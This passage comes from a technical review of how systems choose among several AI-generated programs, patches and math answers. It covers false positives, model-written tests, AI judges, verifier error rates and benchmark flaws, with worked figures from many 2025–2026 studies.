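Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew. The system stops working on a problem once a program passes, so the easy problems drop out early and later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. On any single problem, the share of passing programs that are wrong stays constant, because each program is an independent draw.

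They illustrated this with a simple model whose values came from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. 58% of problems are easy, and each attempt at one is correct with probability 0.87. The other 42% are hard, and each attempt at one is correct with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 problems, these values give the following results.

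| Attempt | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Correct programs returned | Wrong programs returned | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 420 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 57 | 274 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 6 | 179 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 62% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining problems are hard, and a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. With unlimited attempts, pass@k approaches 100%, while the selected success rate levels off at about 72%. Developers therefore have more reason to distrust a program that passes after many failures than one that passes on the first attempt.

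### Choosing k when mistakes are costly

A false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes its tests, can do more harm than no program. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues gave the system a reward of 1 for returning a correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for returning a false positive, and nothing if no program passed. They computed the average reward on HumanEval for every k up to 200, shuffling the order of the stored programs 1,000 times.

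The best k depends on the penalty, as the table shows. With a penalty of 1, the second attempt earns 85 and loses 61, so it is worth making. The third earns 28 and loses 39, so the system should stop after two. With a penalty of 4, the second attempt would earn 85 and lose 244, so the system should stop after one. With a penalty of 8, even the first attempt earns 559 and loses 880, so the system should not try at all.

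If the penalty is c, another attempt raises the expected score only when a program that passes on that attempt is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 89% for a penalty of 8. In the table, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct.

The real samples gave similar results. With a penalty of 4, the best k was 5 or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that the paper compares. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the problems. These figures leave out the cost of computing, and including it could only lower the best k.

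When the penalty was low, many more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, because their false positives rose much more slowly with k, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose steeply. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also did not estimate how much harm a false positive does in practice. The harm from a hidden bug in a payment system might be far more than eight times the benefit of a correct program, while a bug in a throwaway script might do almost no harm.

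### Hu's comparison of selectors

Hu's fixed-pool experiment, from July 2026, used a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B. The model wrote five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and Hu repeated this with three random seeds. The comparison covers 2,888 problem-seed pairs.

| Selector | Selected success rate | Cases fixed | Cases harmed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 72.33% | – | – | – |
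| Smaller model from another family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 17% |
| Model-written tests | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Model from the same family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 69% |
| Oracle selector | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | 100% |

A selector fixes a case when it replaces a wrong first program with a correct one, and harms a case when it does the reverse. The same-family model fixed 199 cases, nearly as many as the public tests did, but lost about half of that gain by harming 98. If it had harmed none, it would have gained 6.9 points instead of 3.5.

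Hu's decomposition separates these effects. A case is recoverable if the first program is wrong and at least one of the others is correct. Then

gain = (recoverable share × fix rate) − (share already correct × harm rate).

For the same-family model, this is 11.74% × 58.7% − 72.33% × 4.69%, or 3.50 points. The first program was correct in 2,089 cases, while only 339 were recoverable. A one-point increase in the harm rate therefore loses about six times as many correct answers as a one-point increase in the fix rate gains. When the first program is usually right, a selector that often replaces it needs to be very accurate.

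Model-written tests had the opposite weakness. They did almost no harm, mainly because they seldom changed which program the system chose. 23% of the cases had no such tests, and at least one program passed them in only 36%. In all other cases, the system kept the first program. Before the experiment, Hu predicted that these tests would beat both models, but the same-family model scored 0.8 points higher, a difference within the margin of error.

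Hu also measured how accurately the tests classified 14,440 programs as correct or incorrect. The public tests classified about 93% of them correctly, and the model-written tests about 53%. Accepting every program would have been right about 72% of the time, so the model-written tests must have rejected many correct programs. Their results were still better than chance, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.248, compared with 0.825 for the public tests. The coefficient is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

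The public tests come with the problem, and contestants can use them too. Programmers outside contests may have nothing comparable, and Hu treats the result from the public tests as an upper bound rather than a forecast for everyday use. The public tests may also overlap with the hidden tests, and Hu checked for overlap on only 50 problems. If the hidden suite includes the public tests, a correct program can never fail them, which would help explain why using them harmed no cases.

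### Mathematics and science questions

On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, Hu's baseline was a majority vote among the five answers. Replacing the vote with a model that chose an answer made the results worse. The same-family model corrected 17 of 750 cases but turned 41 from right to wrong, a net loss of 3.20 percentage points. The smaller model lost 1.87 points, a difference that was only marginally significant.

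Grouping equivalent answers before counting votes gained 4.67 points. The method used algebra software to recognize that answers such as ½ and 0.5 are the same, then chose from the largest group. This fixed 39 cases and harmed 4. The software doesn't check whether an answer solves the problem, so the gain came from counting agreement properly. A separate method that tried to check answers against the question got 419 right, compared with 420 for the majority vote.

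On the graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, the oracle gap was only 18 recoverable cases out of 594. The same-family model fixed 5 and harmed 15, and the smaller model fixed 6 and harmed 20. Even a model that fixed all 18 would have gained only 3 cases overall if it also harmed 15. When Hu used a weaker generator, Qwen3.5-9B, the recoverable share fell to 0.67%, because the model repeated the same answer even more often.

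### Tests written by models

Most programming requests come without tests, so a system that chooses programs by testing them has to write its own tests. A useful test needs an input that exposes a bug and the correct output for that input. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) that models struggle to supply both.

The experiment used faulty programs that passed between 50% and 95% of the hidden tests. Of the ordinary tests written by the small model Qwen2.5 7B, 26% had an input that exposed the bug and 57% had a correct expected output. When the prompt included the faulty program and asked for a test that would break it, the first figure rose to 40% and the second fell to 41%. The share of tests that met both requirements rose only from 14% to 15%. Unusual inputs are more likely to expose a bug, but their correct outputs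 are harder to work out.

Larger models did better. Given the same request, GPT-4o wrote tests that met both requirements a third of the time. Training also helped. Prasad and colleagues introduced bugs into correct programs, collected inputs that exposed the bugs, and used the correct programs to compute the expected outputs. After training on this data, Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests that met both requirements 20% of the time.

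Even imperfect tests can help a system choose a program, because it can combine many of them. In a best-of-10 experiment, Prasad and colleagues generated three tests for each program, pooled them, and chose the program that passed the most. On HumanEval+, a single Qwen2.5 7B program was correct 81.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.5% when a trained reward model chose the program, 85.4% with ordinary model-written tests, and 88.0% with tests from the specially trained model. On MBPP+, the specially trained model's tests raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.1%.

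Counting passes gives every test the same weight, including the wrong ones. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a test's value by its discriminative power, the probability that a correct program passes it minus the probability that a wrong program does. A test that every program passes scores zero. A test with a wrong expected output can still have a positive score if it rejects a larger share of wrong programs than of correct ones. A test with a negative score is misleading, because wrong programs are more likely than correct ones to pass it.

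Calculating this score directly would require knowing which programs are correct. ACES instead estimates it by setting one test aside and ranking the programs by their results on the others. If the programs that pass the excluded test rank highly, ACES gives that test more weight. Sun and colleagues proved that the agreement between the excluded test and the ranking is, on average, proportional to the test's discriminative power, as long as the other tests rank correct programs above wrong ones more often than not.

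The experiments used stored GPT-3.5 outputs, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem. On HumanEval+, counting how many tests each program passed led to a correct choice 69.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the better version of ACES. On MBPP, a method that analyzes the code without running it chose correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 72.4% for ACES.

### Misreadings that code and tests share

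A method based on agreement can fail when the model misreads the task. One MBPP problem asks for the difference between the first even number and the first odd number in a list. In the experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 program returned the absolute value, so it gave 1 instead of −1 for the list [3, 2].

Suppose the same model writes ten tests for this problem. In five, the even number is larger, so the correct program and the faulty one both pass. In the other five, the odd number is larger, and four of these tests wrongly require a positive answer. The faulty program then passes nine tests and the correct one six, so a system that selects the program with the most passes selects the faulty one.

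Comparing the tests with one another makes this worse. If ACES sets aside one of the four wrong tests, the faulty program still ranks first on the others, so the wrong test appears reliable. If it sets aside the one test that exposes the bug, that test conflicts with the remaining ones and appears misleading. More tests from the same model would probably repeat the misreading. A shared misreading also violates an assumption in Sun and colleagues' proof, that a program's results on different tests are independent given whether the program is correct.

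The same problem affects dual execution agreement, a method that looks for programs and tests that support one another. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses it to choose programs and remove bad tests. But as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains, code and tests based on the same misunderstanding can agree with each other and both be wrong. Having a second AI agent do the testing helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misunderstanding, for example by reading the first agent's code. Even then, two copies of the same model may make the same mistake because they had the same training.

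*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) considers an idealized model whose beliefs about programs and tests match perfectly. In this case, choosing the program that passes the most model-written tests gives the same result, on average, as choosing the program whose outputs agree most with those of the other programs, so the tests add no new information. Tests can help when the model can give the right answer to a particular test even though it often writes the wrong program.

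There is some direct evidence of shared errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), as summarized in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), found that model-written tests concentrate on the kinds of mistakes that models make and neglect the more varied mistakes of human programmers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which an AI agent's own checks had missed an error. In 71 of these cases (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to check it shared an untested assumption or error.

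Choosing the right program can still be hard when the candidates come from several models. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled programs from different models. On LiveCodeBench, the best single model solved 130 problems, and choosing from a group of small models solved 142. A perfect selector would have solved 185. Choosing by agreement consistently did badly, because the models often failed in the same way and outvoted a correct program that only one had found.

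Tests can also miss bugs because of the cases they leave out. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests from four models. The tests covered obvious boundary cases but concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and errors, as human testers also do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) notes that tests models write from faulty code expose the bug less often than tests written from the correct version, because they may copy the faulty behavior as the expected result.

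### When model-written tests work well

A model's tests are much more useful when something else supplies the correct outputs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that needed repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. The repaired program had to do what the original did, so the model only had to suggest inputs, and the researchers could obtain the expected outputs by running the original program on the software version from before the update.

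In the main experiment, each repair was a combination of ready-made code fragments, so the researchers could test every possible wrong repair. Of these, 41.0% passed tests on typical inputs. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the update's release notes, cut this to 6.5%. Three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that was given the release notes but not the repairs, cut it to 7.0%. In a later stage, two weaker models wrote inputs but failed the same kind of trial.

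The study found no sign that models were especially bad at catching their own mistakes. On 21 tasks for which every model wrote tests, a model's tests did no worse on its own repairs than on those of other models. The strongest model's tests worked best, which suggests that the test writer's skill matters more than whether it also wrote the repair. The comparison was small, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. Models in this setting also couldn't write a wrong expected output, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of shared misreading in the MBPP example.

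When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments, the tests caught a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes. Of the wrong programs that ran without an error on a typical input, the tests on typical inputs accepted 51.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 71.3% for GPT-5.6-luna, the stronger model. Adding the unusual input cut these shares to 11.4% and 48.1%, though GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, because a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes.

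### What these experiments can establish

A fixed pool allows a fair comparison of selectors, but the size of the gap between them may not hold in other settings. Chen, Zhu and colleagues added 233 wrong repairs that behaved correctly on typical inputs. About 15% to 17% of these passed the tests, compared with 6% to 7% of the earlier wrong repairs. A developer therefore has to measure the tests' false positive rate on the system's own output.

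Hidden tests can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found that AI agents could identify gaps in official test suites from a problem statement and one reference solution. Such gaps make selectors look better than they are, while tests that reject correct programs make them look worse. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests, regardless of model, failed the extended ones. They attributed this mainly to a bug in how the extended suite compares large numbers.

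Familiarity with a benchmark may also distort the results. The HumanEval and MBPP tests have been public for years, and a model that learned from them might write programs that pass the original tests without solving the general problem. Stroebl and colleagues did not investigate this, but if it happened, the false positive rates they measured would overstate the rates on new problems.

Hu's decomposition needs correct labels for a sample of tasks, which someone has to produce before deciding whether a selector is worth using. It also covers only the choice among finished programs. An AI system can also revise a program after it fails a test. This can produce a correct program even when none of the original five was correct, so pass@5 is no longer an upper limit.

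## Coding agents: choosing among patches to real software

A change to a large software project is harder to check than a short program, because it can fix one bug and break something elsewhere. Coding agents are language models that search a project's files, edit them and run commands. Each run produces a patch, a set of edits to the code. Runs on the same problem often produce different patches, so a developer who runs an agent several times has to pick one.

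Most of the experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. Hidden tests then grade its patch, which counts as correct only if it passes all of them, including those that failed on the original code and those that already passed.

As in Hu's experiments, researchers store the patches from several runs and let every selector choose from the same pool. The selectors normally don't see the hidden tests, which serve only to grade their choices.

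### A selector that recovers most of the gap

The strongest evidence that selection can work comes from a software-repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Selecting among eight patches raised the success rate from 67.0% to 76.4%, which is 78% of the gain that perfect selection would have produced. Only 13 of the 118 remaining failures had a correct patch among the eight. Doubling the runs to 16 raised pass@k only from 79.0% to 79.2%, so this model had little more to gain from better selection or more attempts.

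The selector is itself a language model, and it works in three steps:

1. A critic reads the issue and one patch, traces how the bug arises, and answers whether the patch fixes it without breaking anything. Each patch gets five such judgments, and patches with no "yes" drop out.
2. A comparator reads the issue and two of the remaining patches. It writes down a likely cause of the bug, lists what each patch changes, and checks whether the changes address that cause or affect unrelated behavior. It then picks a patch or declares a tie. Each pair goes through this in both orders, and a patch wins only if the comparator picks it both times, because AI judges may favor whichever option comes first.
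3. The patch with the most wins becomes the system's answer.

Neither judge runs any code. Both see at most the first 2,000 characters of the issue and 8,000 characters of each patch.

Without critics, the system solved 75.8% of the issues. Requiring a "yes" from all five critics gave only 76.0%, probably because this excluded some correct patches. The 76.4% is the best result from six settings of the critic threshold, so it may slightly overstate the system's performance, but the six results differ by at most three issues. Simple rules did much worse. Taking the shortest patch solved 69.4%, and taking the patch most similar to the others solved 70.0%.

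Selection was also cheap. Generating the eight patches cost about $0.90 per issue, and comparing every pair once added 7 cents and brought the success rate to 75.5%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite an outside result for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 76.4% of the issues for $1.05 each. The two costs come from different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that eight runs of a small model plus a good selector may do about as well as a stronger model for a similar price.

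### The same method on other models' patches

The method recovered less when other models wrote the patches. The table shows results for four pools of eight patches per issue, with three comparisons per pair and no critics.

| Model that wrote the patches | Average single run | Shortest patch | Selected patch | pass@8 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 69.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
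| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 29.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The nano and Qwen3.6-27B pools have almost the same pass@8, but the selected patch was correct 3.4 percentage points more often in the nano pool. Always taking the shortest patch beat the AI judge in the Gemma pool but did far worse than a random pick in the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool. A developer therefore can't assume that a selector that worked on one model's patches will work on another's.

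A judge can select poorly because it lacks information. In a separate experiment on the Qwen3.6-27B pool, Sunkaraneni and colleagues changed only what the comparator could read. With just the issue and the patches, it selected a correct patch on 67.0% of issues. With access to the project's code as well, it did so on 69.6%. The paper reports recovery of 24% and 40%, respectively. The patches were the same both times, so the gain must come from the extra information or from chance.

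The judge was weak even with that help. Shown a correct and a wrong patch, it declared a tie about a third of the time. When it chose one, it was right 56% of the time without the code and 63% with it. The paper's theorems show that repeated votes can amplify such a weak signal, but only if the judge's mistakes are independent. Qwen3.6-27B also did poorly as a critic, accepting 94% of correct patches and 96% of wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information.

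### Mathematics, proofs and plans

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested the method outside software, where its results ranged from excellent to harmful.

| Task | k | Single attempt | Simple alternative | Selected | pass@k | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, two hardest levels | 8 | 48.8% | 58.6% (majority vote) | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| GSM-Plus (word problems) | 8 | 49.1% | 66.9% (majority vote) | 75.5% | 83.6% | 77% |
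| LiveCodeBench | 5 | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% | 46% |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | 5 | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

On both sets of mathematics problems, the selector recovered most of the gap and clearly beat a majority vote. When the judge compared a correct and a wrong answer to a MATH problem and did not declare a tie, it chose the correct one 98% of the time. Judging used 98% of all the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, came from a newer model family than the models that wrote the answers, and it may have been able to solve many of the problems itself. If so, some of the gain came from having a better solver rather than from selection itself.

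On GSM-Plus, comparing answers in pairs recovered more of the gap than using a critic to score them one at a time. As the pool grew from two answers to eight, pairwise comparison kept recovering 77% to 80% of the gap, while the critic's recovery fell from about 54% to 40%. With eight answers, two or more tied for the critic's top score on 93% of the problems.

The proof result might be due to chance (p = 0.064). It also comes from a situation few users would face, since the selector had to choose among proofs without running the Lean proof checker. Someone who ran Lean on all five proofs would get the full 32.3%.

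An AI judge adds little when such a checker exists. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the first plan was right 59.5% of the time. The AI judge and a simple program that checks whether a plan works each raised this to 99.0%, but the version with the judge used 114 million tokens and the version with the checker used 18 million. On LiveCodeBench, the judge did only as well as the public tests.

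On AlphaNLI, a set of commonsense questions, selection added 0.1 points and used 11 times as many tokens. On CommonGen, which asks for a sentence containing certain words, selection lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%. The grader checked whether every required word appeared, but the comparator evidently chose sentences on some other basis.

### Two other selectors for agents

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on SWE-bench Verified. They trained a model to predict the outcome of a project's tests without running them. The model scores each patch three times, and the system returns the patch with the highest average. Choosing among eight runs per issue this way raised the success rate of their 32-billion-parameter agent from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers, which judge a run by reading its record, reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

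That comparison is unfair to the earlier verifiers. The prompt that Sun, Song and colleagues describe for their selector includes the hidden tests and the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's developers wrote, and tells the model to compare the agent's patch with the reference. A developer with an open bug has neither the hidden tests nor a reference patch. The model may still be useful for its main purpose, training agents on old issues whose fixes are known, but a user couldn't get the 68.2% success rate. The gain of about 4.5 points from the earlier verifiers is a better guide to what a user could expect. The paper plots pass@8 on a graph without stating the number, so recovery can't be calculated exactly for any of the three.

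Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested a selector that needs no training or reference patch. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads two runs and scores each on a 20-step scale. The method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, whereas an ordinary AI judge would return only the most likely score. It repeats this eight times for each of three criteria.

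Averaging gets rid of most ties. In one example, two agents had to speed up a database query, and only one properly checked that its new query gave the same results. Over 100 trials, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the correct run higher 12 times and tied the two runs the other 88. The averaging method scored the correct run higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. If a coin toss had settled the ties, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times.

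The gain on SWE-bench Verified was small. The selector chose among one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which solved 76.1% of the issues on average. Its choices solved 78.2%, though for 84.4% of the issues at least one run succeeded. The gain was somewhat larger on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, where choosing among five runs of GPT-5.5 raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%, with a pass@5 of 92.1%.

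### How the baseline changes recovery

Recovery depends on what the developer would have done without a selector, and these experiments allow several answers.

| Pool | Baseline | Baseline rate | Selected | pass@k | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | One separate run | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Average of the eight runs | 68.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, judge reads the code | Implied by the paper's recovery figure | about 63% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 40% |
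| Qwen3.6-27B, judge reads the code | Average of the eight runs | 66.4% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, judge reads the code | Always the first patch | 68.6% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 9% |
| Three different models | Average of the three | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Three different models | Best single model | 76.8% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2 | Average of the five runs | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

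Raising the baseline by a point lowers both the gain and the gap by a point. This hardly changes the ratio when the selector comes close to pass@k, so the nano result holds whichever baseline one uses. The Qwen result is more sensitive to the choice of baseline because its gain is small, and a point can be a large part of it. Measured against the pool's average, the judge without access to the code would have a recovery of 5% instead of the reported 24%. Its 67.0% is also below what a developer would get by always keeping the first patch.

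For repeated runs of one model, the average of the stored runs is the natural baseline, because it uses the same patches as the selector and is less affected by luck than a single run. When the patches come from several models, the best single model is a better baseline, because most developers would use that model rather than choose one at random for each issue, which is what the average represents. The best of the three models solved 384 issues, and the selector solved 391. The difference of seven issues may be chance, and it required running two more models and judging the patches.

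### The cost of verification

Reading the full record of every run can take more tokens than producing the runs. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this for DeepSWE-Preview, an open 32-billion-parameter agent, with 16 runs per issue. Producing the runs took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing among them took about 1,050,000.

The system chose a patch in four stages. A verifier model read all 16 runs and kept half. The system then ran the project's existing tests on those eight patches, followed by tests written by another model, and used the verifier's scores to choose among the remaining patches. The first stage alone took about 850,000 tokens, because the verifier had to read everything the agent had read and written.

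LatentSift replaces that first stage. Instead of having a second model read each run, it saves the internal numerical states that the agent's model computes while working. It checks whether these states are closer to those from 1,383 successful earlier runs or 1,383 unsuccessful ones, all on other projects. It combines this comparison with the output of a small trained scorer and keeps the higher-scoring half of the runs. This cut verification by 62%, to 392,000 tokens per issue. The success rate went from 59.26% to 60.06%, a difference of about four issues. With two other agents, the method cut verification tokens by about half without lowering the success rate.

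Discarding half of the runs is easier than choosing the final patch. On issues with at least one correct patch, the half that LatentSift kept still contained one 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the half the verifier kept and 93.2% for a random half. Han and colleagues still use a verifier model to make the final choice. LatentSift also needs access to the agent's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide.

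### Whether a passing patch is a correct patch

In all of these results, the hidden tests determine whether a patch counts as correct. But the tests can accept bad patches or reject good ones, and these two errors affect pass@k and recovery differently.

Weak tests inflate pass@k more than pass@1. Suppose an agent can't fix an issue, but 5% of its wrong patches pass the tests. Its measured pass@1 on that issue is 5% and its pass@8 is 34%, when both should be zero. Because the tests count these wrong patches as correct, measured recovery is too high for a selector that chooses them and too low for one that rejects them.

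In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of how often agents pass despite a poor process. They studied 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 issues from SWE-bench Verified and classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. They rated each run by comparing its sequence of steps with those of other successful runs on the same issue. Runs scored badly if, for example, the agent kept retrying similar edits or never checked its work.

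This is mostly a judgment of how the agent worked, and a patch that took forty clumsy attempts may still be good. For someone who only receives the patch, such a run should count toward pass@k. The errors that matter here are in one category of 41 runs (3.6% of all passes), in which the agent seems to have made only part of the fix and the tests did not catch what was missing. That count is uncertain because Sahoo and colleagues assigned the categories automatically from features of the run.

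Tests that are too strict cause the opposite error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended after finding serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

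Some of those tests check for details that the task description leaves out, so they fail patches that work. If the tests reject every correct patch, the task counts as unsolved. That lowers pass@k but adds nothing to the gain or the gap, so it doesn't affect recovery. The effect is worse when the tests reject only some correct patches. Suppose all eight patches fix a bug, but only two use the exact error message that a hidden test expects. Pass@8 is correctly 100%, while pass@1 is 25%. The task description doesn't give the wording, so a selector also scores about 25%. The measured oracle gap is then 75 points when the true gap is zero, and the selector's recovery looks far worse than it is.

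The audit also found weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code, may reject a patch that passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

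Maintainers also disagree with one another about human work. They approved only 68% of the 47 original human patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had once accepted. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap between test scores and the lower approval rates from 35 points to 24, but about half of the passing patches would still not have been merged.

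Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had accepted a wrong patch. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the gap is larger than the tests' error rate. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. An earlier METR study found a similar kind of gap with larger changes, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

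Strict tests seem to be a smaller problem on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them.

If the goal is a patch that maintainers would merge, the test-based pass@k is too high. METR reviewed only one patch per model for each issue, so its results don't show how much pass@8 would fall, but they give a reason to expect lower recovery. Suppose six of eight patches pass the tests, and a maintainer would merge each of the six with an independent probability of one half. At least one patch would then be mergeable 98% of the time. A selector that predicted test results perfectly, but had no information about maintainers' preferences, would return a mergeable patch only half the time. Patches from the same model probably share faults, which would make 98% too high, but the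 selector would still need to detect qualities that the hidden tests don't measure.

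## Reward models, votes and judges choosing among mathematics answers

When a mathematics problem has a single numerical answer, there is little dispute about what counts as correct. A program can check each candidate against the answer key, so experimenters know which candidates are right and can study the selector's mistakes in isolation. A user without the key still has to rely on a vote, a reward model or an AI judge to choose one.

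### A perfect grader with errors added

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, started with an error-free selector and added errors at a known rate. A small open model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A program compared each answer with the answer key, and Hou reversed a chosen share of its verdicts at random. Every version of the selector chose from the same stored answers.

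| Selector | Selected success rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (one answer) | 20.9% | – |
| Grader with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% |
| Grader that checks only the format | 21.3% | 1% |
| Grader with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| Grader with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Perfect grader (pass@32) | 77.2% | 100% |

A grader that is right 90% of the time lost 43% of the oracle gap. It accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, like the verifier in the earlier worked example. It does badly on hard questions because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. If only one of the 32 answers is correct, a random pick from the accepted answers is right about 27% of the time. That drops to 7% when 30% of verdicts are reversed instead of 10%.

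The format check failed because it had few answers to reject. In a separate test with the same prompt, 94% of the model's answers had the required format.

Hou also used the faulty graders to train the model by reinforcement learning, where the errors did much less damage. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement achieved with a perfect grader. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors mostly cancel out, while a selector's choice on one question depends on only a few verdicts. The perfect-grader run used only one random seed, so these percentages are rough.

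Random errors are also the least harmful kind. A real reward model may consistently misjudge answers that contain the same type of mistake. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared the two kinds of error in training. Independent reversals left the direction of the training update intact on every model, while reversals that followed a shared rule turned it steadily away from the correct direction. Shared errors also do more harm in selection, because votes can't cancel them out.

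### Reward models and large pools

GSM8K comes from an early study of trained selectors, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers tuned a GPT-3 model on the problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labeled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, then trained a second model to predict the label. For a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct. A 6-billion-parameter model with this selector slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

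Accuracy rose as the pool grew to about 400 candidate solutions and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In Dorner and colleagues' terms, the verifier's ROC curve must have been non-concave on at least some questions, meaning that some top-scoring solutions were less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions helped, because a single wrong solution with a high score could no longer determine the answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

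Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of this rise and fall, though for general instructions rather than mathematics. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judge and treated its score as the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used them to select answers.

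Their formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the system's output away from what the generator would ordinarily produce. For best-of-n with k candidates it is

KL = ln k − (k − 1)/k.

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality over a single response is

R = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the selector's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

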